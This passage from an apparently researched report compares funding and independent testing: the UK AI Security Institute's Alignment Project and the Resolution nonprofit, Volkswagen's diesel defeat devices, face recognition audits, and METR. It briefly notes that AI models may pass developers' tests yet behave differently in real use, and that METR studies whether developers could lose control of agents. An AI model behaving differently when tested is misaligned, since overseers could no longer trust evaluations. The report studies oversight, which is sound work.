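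Several features of the fund limit the danger. The institute and its reviewers choose the projects, and donors have no part in the choice, according to the institute's account of the process. The fund has many backers, so it could survive the loss of any one of them, although losing OpenAI would weaken it. The fund's grants go to outside researchers, so the testers' salaries would not be at risk if a company stopped contributing.

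Companies also have less reason to interfere with the Alignment Project's research than with an evaluation, because a theorem about training or a study of incentives is unlikely to embarrass a particular company, whereas a failed safety test might delay a product. A fund with companies as donors might still neglect awkward subjects, and three examples out of 60 are too few to show whether the Alignment Project has.

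Even if donors have no say in which projects are selected, the institute has its own reasons to please them. It needs OpenAI and Anthropic to share unreleased models, and presumably wants them to contribute again. Its staff could avoid a provocative project without any company asking them to. The institute could reduce doubts about its selections by publishing the names of its reviewers and what each donor gave.

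A more immediate conflict of interest involves Bengio, who sits on the institute's advisory board and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the 60 grants. There is no evidence that he took part in the decision, but the institute did not mention his position in its announcement or explain there how the reviewers dealt with it. Public funders commonly face this problem in small fields, where the best judges of a proposal are often colleagues or rivals of the applicants.

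People also move between the fund's backers. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a job at Anthropic and resigned from ARIA in September 2026 after Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Nothing suggests that Clifford influenced any of the Alignment Project's grants.

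Meanwhile, the government is accepting much larger gifts from the same companies. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. If the lab builds its methods around these models, it may find it hard to change suppliers.

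### A $160 million nonprofit

In June 2026 Irving and six others launched Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit originally called Sequent. Two of the founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, had worked with him at the institute. Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop during training.

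Resolution doubts that AI companies' mostly experimental methods can establish in advance that a far more capable system will be safe. A model may behave well in every test its developers can devise, then behave differently on a long real-world task. The founders want principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over. One approach is to try to prove that a training method, given enough time and data, makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning systems. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks, so it plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

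The founders admit that all of their approaches could fail. They plan to use AI models for much of the mathematics and programming, but are not confident that automated research will work in time. They are staying outside the AI companies partly so that they are free to say publicly if they find only obstacles.

Within weeks of the launch, Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, agreed to pay for all of this. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work requires. The news outlet Pirate Wires reported the announcement on 10 July in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

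| | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27m (about $36m) | $160m (about £119m), a third of it conditional |
| Source | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Coefficient Giving |
| Recipients | 60 projects, mostly in different places | One organisation, aiming for 40–80 staff within two years |
| Selection | Open competition, expert reviewers and a moderation board | Coefficient's grantmakers |

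Even the guaranteed part of the grant is three times the size of the Alignment Project. The full grant is almost exactly what the Treasury added for the whole institute in October.

Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. It has simplified its procedures, so a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This lets researchers start sooner, but it makes grants depend heavily on a few people's judgement. The Alignment Project ran a slower competition and divided a smaller sum among 60 teams, many of which Coefficient's grantmakers might never have met.

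### Does the private money add to public capacity?

Resolution has drawn staff from the British government. Besides the three founders, more researchers from the institute's alignment team are joining. Those leaving are a small part of the institute's technical staff of more than 100, but they include its chief scientist and the person who ran operations for its main grant programme.

The grant probably did not cause Irving to leave. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would remain an adviser to the institute. He gave no date beyond "soon", and Resolution's launch announcement in June still listed him as UK AISI's chief scientist. That announcement also set a target of $100–150 million, so the founders had committed to the plan before they made the grant public. The prospect of such a large sum may still have helped persuade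 some of the others. Resolution pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities, though less than the leading AI companies once their shares are included.

The move may well benefit alignment research as a whole. The researchers now have far more money to continue much the same work, most of which they intend to publish. The base grant also includes a small budget to support other groups. Irving once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, but now considers that a mistake. He believes the companies' safety teams have settled on too narrow a range of methods, and that independent groups can widen it.

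The grant does not make up for the British government's loss of nearby experts. A mathematician in Berkeley can prove the same theorem as one in London, but is less likely to be present when officials decide what to ask of a company. Resolution may also find it harder to obtain the newest models. Its founders expect that companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack strong security, and may sometimes be unable to because someone else has a say in who gets access. They hope that a large organisation will be able to afford the necessary security.

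Resolution could also make it harder for other groups to hire, and its founders acknowledge that they may add to the shortage of experienced researchers. They don't currently plan to take on people who still need a lot of supervision. If every well-funded group did the same, the field would depend on universities, training programmes and public institutes to train new researchers, and the well-funded groups would then hire away the best of them.

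The institute's leadership also changed for reasons other than Resolution. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September because of personal circumstances and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. By late November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors. Within about six months, the institute had changed its leadership and lost its full-time chief technology officer, while its budget was about to grow.

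People have also moved to the institute. Irving came from Google DeepMind, Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Davies chose the red team over a technology job in San Francisco. Irving considers the institute an especially good place to start a career, because young researchers can do advanced work under experienced leaders and see it affect policy. The institute now has to find more of those leaders. In his farewell post, Irving invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job, and Resolution is also looking for research directors.

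## The road tests that exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions

UK AISI can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. American car regulators have much more power, because no manufacturer may sell a new model without their approval. Volkswagen still deceived them for seven model years, selling diesel cars that passed the official laboratory test but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured the difference, using a grant of $69,387 from a nonprofit. Regulators did not get Volkswagen to explain it until September 2015, and the company later agreed to two settlements worth up to $19 billion.

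### Why the official test missed the problem

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Before a company can sell a car in the United States, it has to send test results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and obtain a certificate. California has its own rules and regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In the main federal test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a set sequence of speeds for about half an hour. Because the sequence is fixed, regulators can repeat a result and compare cars fairly, but engineers also know exactly what a car has to do to pass.

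Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. In its plea agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that managers realised around 2006 that they could not produce a diesel engine that met the new American limit and still appealed to enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the official speed sequence and kept emissions within the limit during a test, but made the emissions controls much less effective in ordinary driving. A later version also monitored the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers.

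American law calls such software a defeat device and bans it. Some of Volkswagen's own engineers objected to it in 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

Regulators had other checks, but they had the same weakness as the first test. Manufacturers had to retest some cars that customers had driven for at least 50,000 miles, again on rollers. EPA tested only a few dozen used cars a year in its own laboratory. It had rules for testing heavy truck engines on the road, but none for cars.

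### Two Volkswagens and a BMW

Portable equipment lets engineers measure exhaust while someone drives the car in traffic. A heated tube carries some of the exhaust to analysers inside the car, and a meter measures the total exhaust flow. After correcting for the time the exhaust takes to reach the analysers, the engineers multiply the concentration of nitrogen oxides by the flow to get the weight emitted each second. They add up these amounts and divide by the distance driven. A car that emitted 15 grams over 25 km would average 0.6 grams per km, about 15 times the American limit of 0.04.

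The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit funded mostly by foundations, asked for such tests in November 2012. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars there emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit on certain routes. American limits were stricter, so the ICCT hoped that European diesels sold in the United States would show European legislators what manufacturers could achieve, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (2016). The ICCT was not looking for fraud. The university had proposed options costing $193,662 in total, and the ICCT paid for just over a third of that.

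The team rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5, and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. It didn't need the manufacturers' permission. The Jetta had a trap that collects nitrogen oxides and then converts them. The other two cars sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust to help turn the gases into harmless nitrogen and water.

Drivers took all three cars over five routes in California. One was mostly motorway, one climbed about 1,000 metres into the mountains near Los Angeles, and the others went through the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The Los Angeles city route followed nearly the same streets that engineers had used to develop the official test's speed sequence, so a car that passed the test should also have passed there.

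Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They called the cars only A, B and C in that report and identified them later.

| Car | Official test sequence, in the laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
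| BMW X5 | no result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. The car's equipment could evidently control emissions on a real road, at least when the engine was under light load.

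The laboratory figures came from CARB's test centre in El Monte, where CARB let the team run both Volkswagens on the rollers. During the same sessions, the engineers compared their portable instruments with CARB's. These checks made it unlikely that the cars or the instruments were faulty. The equipment and two people made the Jetta about 9% heavier than the official test assumed, but the extra weight could not raise its emissions fifteenfold.

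The team was able to compare road and laboratory results partly by luck. It had planned to drive around its home town of Morgantown and in northern Florida, but its search for suitable cars took it to southern California, near CARB's laboratory. Without the laboratory tests, the team would still have found high emissions on the road, but Volkswagen could more easily have blamed wear or poor maintenance in the two cars.

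### What the researchers did not know

Thompson and colleagues showed that the two Volkswagens performed very differently in the laboratory and on the road, but could not show why. They suggested a partial explanation for the Jetta: diesel cars occasionally burn off the soot in their particle filters, which might prevent the nitrogen oxide trap from clearing itself. On three routes, the Jetta's emissions were 19% to 97% higher in runs when the filter was burning off soot. This could account for at most a doubling of emissions, and the Jetta also far exceeded the limit when the filter was not cleaning itself.

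The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the American limit in most kinds of driving, but the BMW was a heavier, more expensive car with a different engine, so its results did not show that Volkswagen had cheated. The engineers warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. According to Kimball (2015), in *The research team that caught Volkswagen*, Daniel Carder, who ran the centre, and his team had no idea that their data would bring down the head of Volkswagen.

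Even many more road tests would have left the cause uncertain. The software was hidden inside the cars' control systems, and the evidence that Volkswagen had written it to deceive regulators was in company emails and the memories of its staff. A much larger grant would not have given the university the right to demand the emails or question the staff.

### From the report to the admission

The team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered the final report on 15 May. Volkswagen learned of the results in March, and on 28 April employees briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the defeat device. Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

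CARB, working with EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions and ran its own tests. The company offered a series of technical explanations and repairs, and in December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. It also told regulators and customers that a software update from around that year would improve the cars, but the update included the steering wheel check, which made the software better at recognising a test. CARB tested cars after the recall and found that their emissions on the road were still too high.

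The two agencies then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Without approval, it could not sell them in the United States. On 3 September 2015, about 16 months after the university delivered its report, Volkswagen admitted to both agencies that it had used a defeat device.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2015 | EPA and CARB accuse Volkswagen of violations involving about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines |
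| 23 September 2015 | Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigns |
| 2 November 2015 | The agencies issue a second set of notices, about 3.0-litre engines |
| 4 January 2016 | The Justice Department sues Volkswagen for EPA |
| 12 January 2016 | CARB rejects Volkswagen's plan for repairing the smaller-engined cars |
| 28 June 2016 | Volkswagen agrees to spend up to $14.7 billion over those cars |
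| 20 December 2016 | It agrees to recall 83,000 cars with the larger engine and pay for pollution cuts |
| 11 January 2017 | It agrees to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties |

The settlement dates and sums come from EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. The government's case covered about 590,000 vehicles in all, according to EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*. Much of the $14.7 billion was for buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners.

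In CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the agencies credited the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led to the investigation. This seems fair, since the agencies' own routine checks had found nothing in the years the cars were on sale. The university could publish its measurements, but it had no power to block the sale of the next year's models, reject an inadequate repair plan or prosecute anyone for destroying documents, one of the charges Volkswagen admitted. If the agencies had ignored the report, Volkswagen could have gone on treating the results as an engineering problem.

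Regulators could also extend the investigation to cars the university had never driven. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen in its letter of 2 November that it had used a new screening method, in addition to the standard tests, on a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg, both from the group of models with the larger engine. A private grant had paid for tests of three cars, and public laboratories then applied the idea much more widely. A federal laboratory later did the same after a university audit of face recognition software.

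### Tougher checks in America and Europe

American regulators could change their methods quickly because the law already banned defeat devices. On 25 September 2015, a week after the first notices, EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests designed to find them. CARB told carmakers that it would use enhanced tests on modern diesel cars. Companies could no longer rely on knowing in advance everything their cars would have to do in the laboratory. In 2016, Carder and colleagues suggested going further, with "surprise" speed sequences or ones that regulators would change periodically, and with road tests like those for trucks.

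European officials had known for years that the laboratory test was inadequate. The European Commission's own research centre had published its road measurements in 2011, and a Commission working group then spent two years comparing possible new tests. Thompson and colleagues reported that the group's two promising candidates were laboratory tests with randomly generated speed sequences and road tests with portable equipment.

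By October 2014, the working group was preparing to add road tests to the EU's approval rules. That month, the ICCT (2014) published results from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, including the three cars tested in California. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data took part in the group. The West Virginia measurements had therefore entered the European debate almost a year before the scandal, although the two Volkswagens were not the good example the ICCT had hoped to present.

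EU governments approved a road test procedure in May 2015, at first only for monitoring. They had not yet agreed how much a car could emit on the road, or when the limit would become binding. On 28 October, less than six weeks after the American notices, they settled both. From September 2017, new models could emit no more than 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and from 2020 no more than 1.5 times.

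In a real-driving test, the car carries portable equipment through ordinary traffic in a city, on country roads and on a motorway. Traffic varies, so software can't recognise the test by matching a fixed sequence of speeds. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer might still design a car to perform well only within those limits.

Governments had chosen a more generous allowance than the Commission proposed, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. With that allowance, the European laboratory limit of 0.08 grams per km became a first road limit of about 0.17. Cars as dirty as the two Volkswagens would still have failed, since the Passat averaged at least 0.2 on the California routes and the Jetta at least 0.6.

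Europe was already moving towards road tests before the scandal. The scandal probably helped governments agree on binding limits so soon, since further delay would have been hard to defend that autumn, but they might have reached a similar agreement a little later without it. Even so, they did not accept the strictest option on offer.

The scandal had a clearer effect on the EU's 2018 law on vehicle approval and market checks. A manufacturer needed approval from only one national authority to sell a model throughout the EU, and other countries had little power to challenge a lax decision. The Commission was already reviewing this system when the scandal broke in September 2015. It then concluded that the system needed more far-reaching reform, which it proposed in January 2016. The new law, which has applied since September 2020, requires national authorities to check cars already on the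 market. It also lets the Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers.

Europe's experience before 2015 also shows that independent measurements can achieve little if no authority acts on them. European researchers had earlier and more extensive evidence of high diesel emissions than the West Virginia team, and European law also banned defeat devices, but American regulators were the ones who forced Volkswagen to explain itself.

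### The public money behind a $69,387 study

The study cost the ICCT so little because the university already had people who knew how to do it. The centre opened in 1989 and mostly tests heavy-duty engines, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*. Public agencies had paid for much of its earlier work. The sponsors of West Virginia University's *California Heavy Heavy-Duty Diesel Truck Emissions Characterization* (2004) included EPA, the Energy Department, CARB and a southern Californian air pollution agency, as well as the engine makers' trade association.

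The university's experience with road testing came partly from an earlier cheating case. In 1998 the US government reached a settlement with seven makers of heavy diesel engines, whose software let trucks pass the laboratory test but emit more nitrogen oxides on the motorway. The settlement required the companies to pay for road tests of their engines, and West Virginia engineers developed portable equipment for this. The government had therefore created demand for this skill 15 years before the ICCT needed it.

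For the Volkswagen study, the team used a newer commercial system made by the Japanese company Horiba, whose representatives had first contacted the centre about the ICCT's project. But the team still had to know how to choose routes, check the instruments and recognise an implausible result. Gregory Thompson, who led the study, had also supervised a thesis on ways of judging road measurements from heavy engines, *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method* (Music, 2011). A foundation paying for the whole effort from the beginning would have had to support a laboratory for many years before there was anything to report about Volkswagen.

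The study's success did little to secure the centre's future. In July 2016, a month after the $14.7 billion settlement, Carder told The New York Times that he still had sleepless nights over how to pay his staff. *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (Ewing, 2016) reports that the centre spent about $1.5 million a year and got only a fraction of that from the university, which was cutting its contribution. The ICCT's grant would have covered less than three weeks of the centre's spending.

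## The university audit of face recognition and the federal tests that followed

Public laboratories confirmed West Virginia University's results for Volkswagen and extended the tests to other cars. NIST, a public agency, did something similar for AI. In 2018 two academics reported that commercial software mistook the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Amazon, whose product did badly in a follow-up study, objected that guessing a person's sex is not the same task as identifying someone. In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, using photographs that government agencies had collected, and found large differences between groups in identification too. Lawmakers in America and Europe have drawn on this research, though they also had other reasons to restrict the technology.

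### The faces of 1,270 parliamentarians

Joy Buolamwini started the project in 2016 as a master's student at MIT, after face detection software had trouble with her own face. Developers were testing such software on collections of photographs in which most people had lighter skin, about 80% in one collection released by NIST and 86% in another. A program could therefore score well overall while often failing on people with darker skin.

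The government's testing programme at NIST had already evaluated software that labels faces as male or female, and reported in 2015 that the software made more mistakes on women. But the evaluation used people's country of origin as a rough guide to ethnicity, and none of the ten places it covered was in Africa or the Caribbean.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of faces from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the three darkest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The table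 shows how often each service got a person's sex wrong.

| Service in 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's service mislabelled about 94 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, but a customer who saw only the overall 12% error rate would not have known this.

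Some African parliaments had published lower-quality portraits than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. So the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were good and the members' skin types varied most. There Microsoft's service mislabelled 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not attribute the errors to skin colour alone. The darker-skinned women may also have differed from the people in the companies' training photographs in face shape or in how they presented themselves.

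It is unclear who paid for the study. Neither the paper nor the master's thesis behind it, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), acknowledges a funder. Timnit Gebru was a graduate student at Stanford at the time, according to MIT News, so MIT and Stanford presumably bore most of the cost. The tests must have been cheap, because any developer could buy access to the services.

### What the companies changed

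In December 2017, about seven weeks before the results became public, the researchers sent the companies a version of the paper with the product names removed. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Microsoft had cut the gap in error rates between its best and worst groups from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, Face++ from 33.7 to 3.6, and IBM from 34.4 to 16.7. The new test also included Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's software mislabelled 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

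Public criticism probably hurried the first three companies, since IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they released their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so the researchers could not tell whether those two had improved more slowly. A better score on the same 1,270 faces also doesn't guarantee fewer errors on other faces.

These error rates are now out of date. IBM no longer makes face recognition or face analysis software, and Microsoft decided to retire its gender classification in 2023, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini founded the League to campaign against harmful uses of AI.

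### Amazon's objection

Amazon, which was promoting Rekognition to police forces, disputed the follow-up the day after the results came out. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud division, AWS, set out the company's case in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. The researchers had tested facial analysis, which estimates traits such as a person's sex or whether they are smiling, whereas police use facial recognition, which compares faces to find a match. Wood said that Amazon built the two features with different technology and different training data, so errors in one could not be used to measure the accuracy of the other. The think tank ITIF agreed, and its *Note to Press* (2019) called them "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

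Wood also complained that the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition and had not said how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 photographs and found no significant difference between six ethnic groups in how accurately it judged sex. To test face recognition, Amazon had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at the 99% confidence level that it recommended to police.

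Amazon was right that the audit had not measured recognition. Amazon's own results were less persuasive, because Wood gave few details and outsiders could not check them. Some police forces were also ignoring the recommended confidence threshold. Biometric Update reported that a sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it did not set one.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, replied that officials could abuse the technology however accurate it was. When *Gender Shades* came out, she had argued that developers used the same data-driven methods to judge sex and to identify people. A group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio defended her on similar grounds, saying that bias in one kind of system "is cause for concern in the other", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers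 Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). If companies trained both kinds of system on photographs that included few darker-skinned women, both might fail on such women. This was a good reason to test face recognition directly, as NIST had already begun to do on a smaller scale.

### How NIST tested recognition itself

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a miss occurs when two photographs of the same person fall below it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. Most operators apply the same threshold to everyone, so a group will have more false matches if photographs of its different members tend to get higher similarity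 scores.

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were American mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration benefit applications and border crossings. NIST had reported on differences between groups about once a month since 2017, but with fewer photographs and only for algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. The new study also covered algorithms that search a database for a match.

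The NIST researchers found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. For example, if a system wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people from Eastern Europe, a rate a hundred times higher for another group would mean one wrong match in 1,000 pairs. In the photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were usually two to five times as common among women as among men. In American mugshots, the highest rates were among American Indians.

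Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asians, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Miss rates varied much less between groups than false match rates did, usually by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots they were lowest for Black people.

The harm from a false match depends on how people use the system. A false match may let an intruder through a locked door, or lead police to an innocent person when they search a database for a suspect. The Algorithmic Justice League notes that Robert Williams was arrested in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him. But some investigators ask the software for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces, and choose among them. The system then always returns that many faces, so differences in false match rates matter less than how well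 the investigators choose.

Most algorithms that search a database had similar differences between groups, but a few very accurate ones had no detectable difference in false matches. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses this exception to question claims that the technology is inherently biased. That is a fair reading of the best algorithms, but a police force may have bought a different one, and NIST advised buyers to check how their own algorithm performed.

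Grother and colleagues agreed that two earlier studies of gender classification, evidently *Gender Shades* and its follow-up, had not tested face recognition, although many people cited them as if they had. Amazon had therefore been right about the method. But Grother and colleagues also gave those studies as one reason for doing their own, which showed large differences between groups in face recognition too, so Amazon's critics had been right to worry about the technology.

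The NIST study did not include Rekognition, because NIST tests software that companies submit and Amazon had not submitted it. Amazon said that nobody could download Rekognition for testing outside Amazon's own computers.

### Why a grant could not have paid for the same study

A foundation could have paid for the computers and researchers, but it could not have supplied the photographs. Government agencies had collected them from people who were arrested, applied for visas or crossed the border, and could not simply give millions of them to a university. NIST does not share its test photographs even with the companies that take part, according to the trade magazine Machine Design, which described a similar test in 2018. This prevents developers from adjusting their software to the test.

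The researchers needed so many photographs because false matches are rare. The roughly 271 darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* can be paired in about 36,600 ways. If an algorithm wrongly matched one pair in 100,000, a test on those women would probably find no false matches. The set also had only one portrait of each person, so it could not have been used to measure misses.

NIST also needed the cooperation of the companies, which submitted their algorithms voluntarily and allowed the agency to publish the results. A good result from NIST can help a company sell to governments, which gives it a reason to risk a bad one. A university has less to offer companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru could test only what the companies already sold to the public.

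Universities could still do smaller studies of recognition. The Florida Institute of Technology and its partners had tested four algorithms on American mugshots and found more false matches, but fewer misses, among African Americans than among white Americans. Their result agreed with NIST's, but someone buying a different algorithm could learn little about it from their study. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them.

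### City bans and company moratoria

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and Somerville, in Massachusetts, and Oakland followed that summer. NIST had not yet published its study, so the study can't have influenced these bans. According to San Francisco's ordinance, the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's freedom from constant government monitoring. The concern about racial injustice is consistent with the MIT research, although the ordinance didn't mention that research, while the concern about monitoring would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

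Buolamwini cited both audits in written testimony to a House committee in May 2019 (Buolamwini, 2019) and again in testimony to the House science committee that June (Buolamwini, 2019). Kamala Harris, then a senator, also referred to *Gender Shades* in letters asking federal agencies about face recognition. Members of Congress proposed several bills, including a moratorium in 2020, but none became law.

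IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales of face recognition to police in June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM left the business, Amazon paused police use for a year and later extended the pause, and Microsoft promised to wait for a federal law. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the protests over Floyd's murder explain the timing much better. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap in its gender classifier two years earlier and still decided not to sell face recognition to police. The Algorithmic Justice League, which has good reason to emphasise the audits, also links the companies' decisions to Floyd's murder and growing opposition to surveillance.

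Two states made testing a condition of using face recognition. Washington's 2020 law requires companies that supply it to public agencies to let outsiders test it for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. To supply those agencies, Amazon would have to allow such tests even if nobody could download its software. Virginia almost banned local police from using face recognition in 2021, but decided in 2022 to allow approved systems. To be approved, an algorithm must have been tested by NIST, correctly matched at least 98% of people in a relevant set of photographs, and shown minimal variation across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

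Under Virginia's law, the state can't approve an algorithm without NIST's results. But the law also gave police a way to use a technology that Buolamwini had wanted them to stop using. Better measurement can make a ban seem less necessary, which may disappoint the researchers who first asked for the measurements.

### The European rules

The European Commission cited Buolamwini and Gebru's paper in a footnote to its February 2020 White Paper on AI, as an example of racial and gender bias in facial analysis. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In recitals 32 and 54, which explain the reasons for the Act's binding articles, legislators warned that technical inaccuracies in remote biometric identification can lead to biased results and discrimination, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Remote biometric identification means recognising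 people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. None of the Act's recitals mentions Buolamwini and Gebru's paper.

The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating people suspected of serious crimes. It classes other remote identification as high-risk, so developers will have to meet accuracy requirements and use suitably representative data. This category excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

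The research supports the requirements for accuracy and data more directly than it supports the ban. Recital 32 also says that live face recognition can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from attending protests. European legislators could have wanted a ban for those reasons alone, and many campaigners did. *Gender Shades* gave the Commission a clear example of discrimination to cite, but we can't tell whether the Act would have been weaker without it.

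### Where testing and the law stand in 2026

The European ban has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk biometric systems don't apply yet. The United States still relies mainly on city and state laws, so police software that is legal in one city may be banned in another.

In 2023, NIST split its testing programme into one part for face recognition and another for face analysis, which includes estimating a person's age. NIST tests new algorithms as developers submit them, and its laboratories have so far kept nearly all their funding despite the White House's proposed cuts. A police force choosing software in 2026 should therefore use NIST's latest results for the exact version it plans to buy, rather than the 2019 figures. It may also need to test that version on its own photographs, because NIST's 2019 study did not use images from surveillance cameras or the internet.

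## Nonprofit evaluators and the first laws on frontier AI

NIST could test face recognition on millions of photographs because government agencies had collected them. The comparable evidence about frontier models, such as unreleased versions and records of what AI agents did inside a company, belongs to the developers. Two donor-funded nonprofits in Berkeley, California, METR and Redwood Research, saw a good deal of it in 2026 only because developers gave them access. METR has also influenced regulation through an idea it published in 2023, a version of which is now part of the rules in California, New York and the EU.

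### Two evaluators and their donors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that returned its FTX grant. The team became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and has written that she later sold all her OpenAI shares to limit any conflict with METR's work.

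In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation, though donors may pay it over several years. METR got its first large-scale funding from The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew and Packard charities, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, Longview's pooled funds and staff of the trading firm Jane Street. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a supporter, although the list is incomplete. Governments also pay for part of its work, since METR names UK AISI as a supporter and earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

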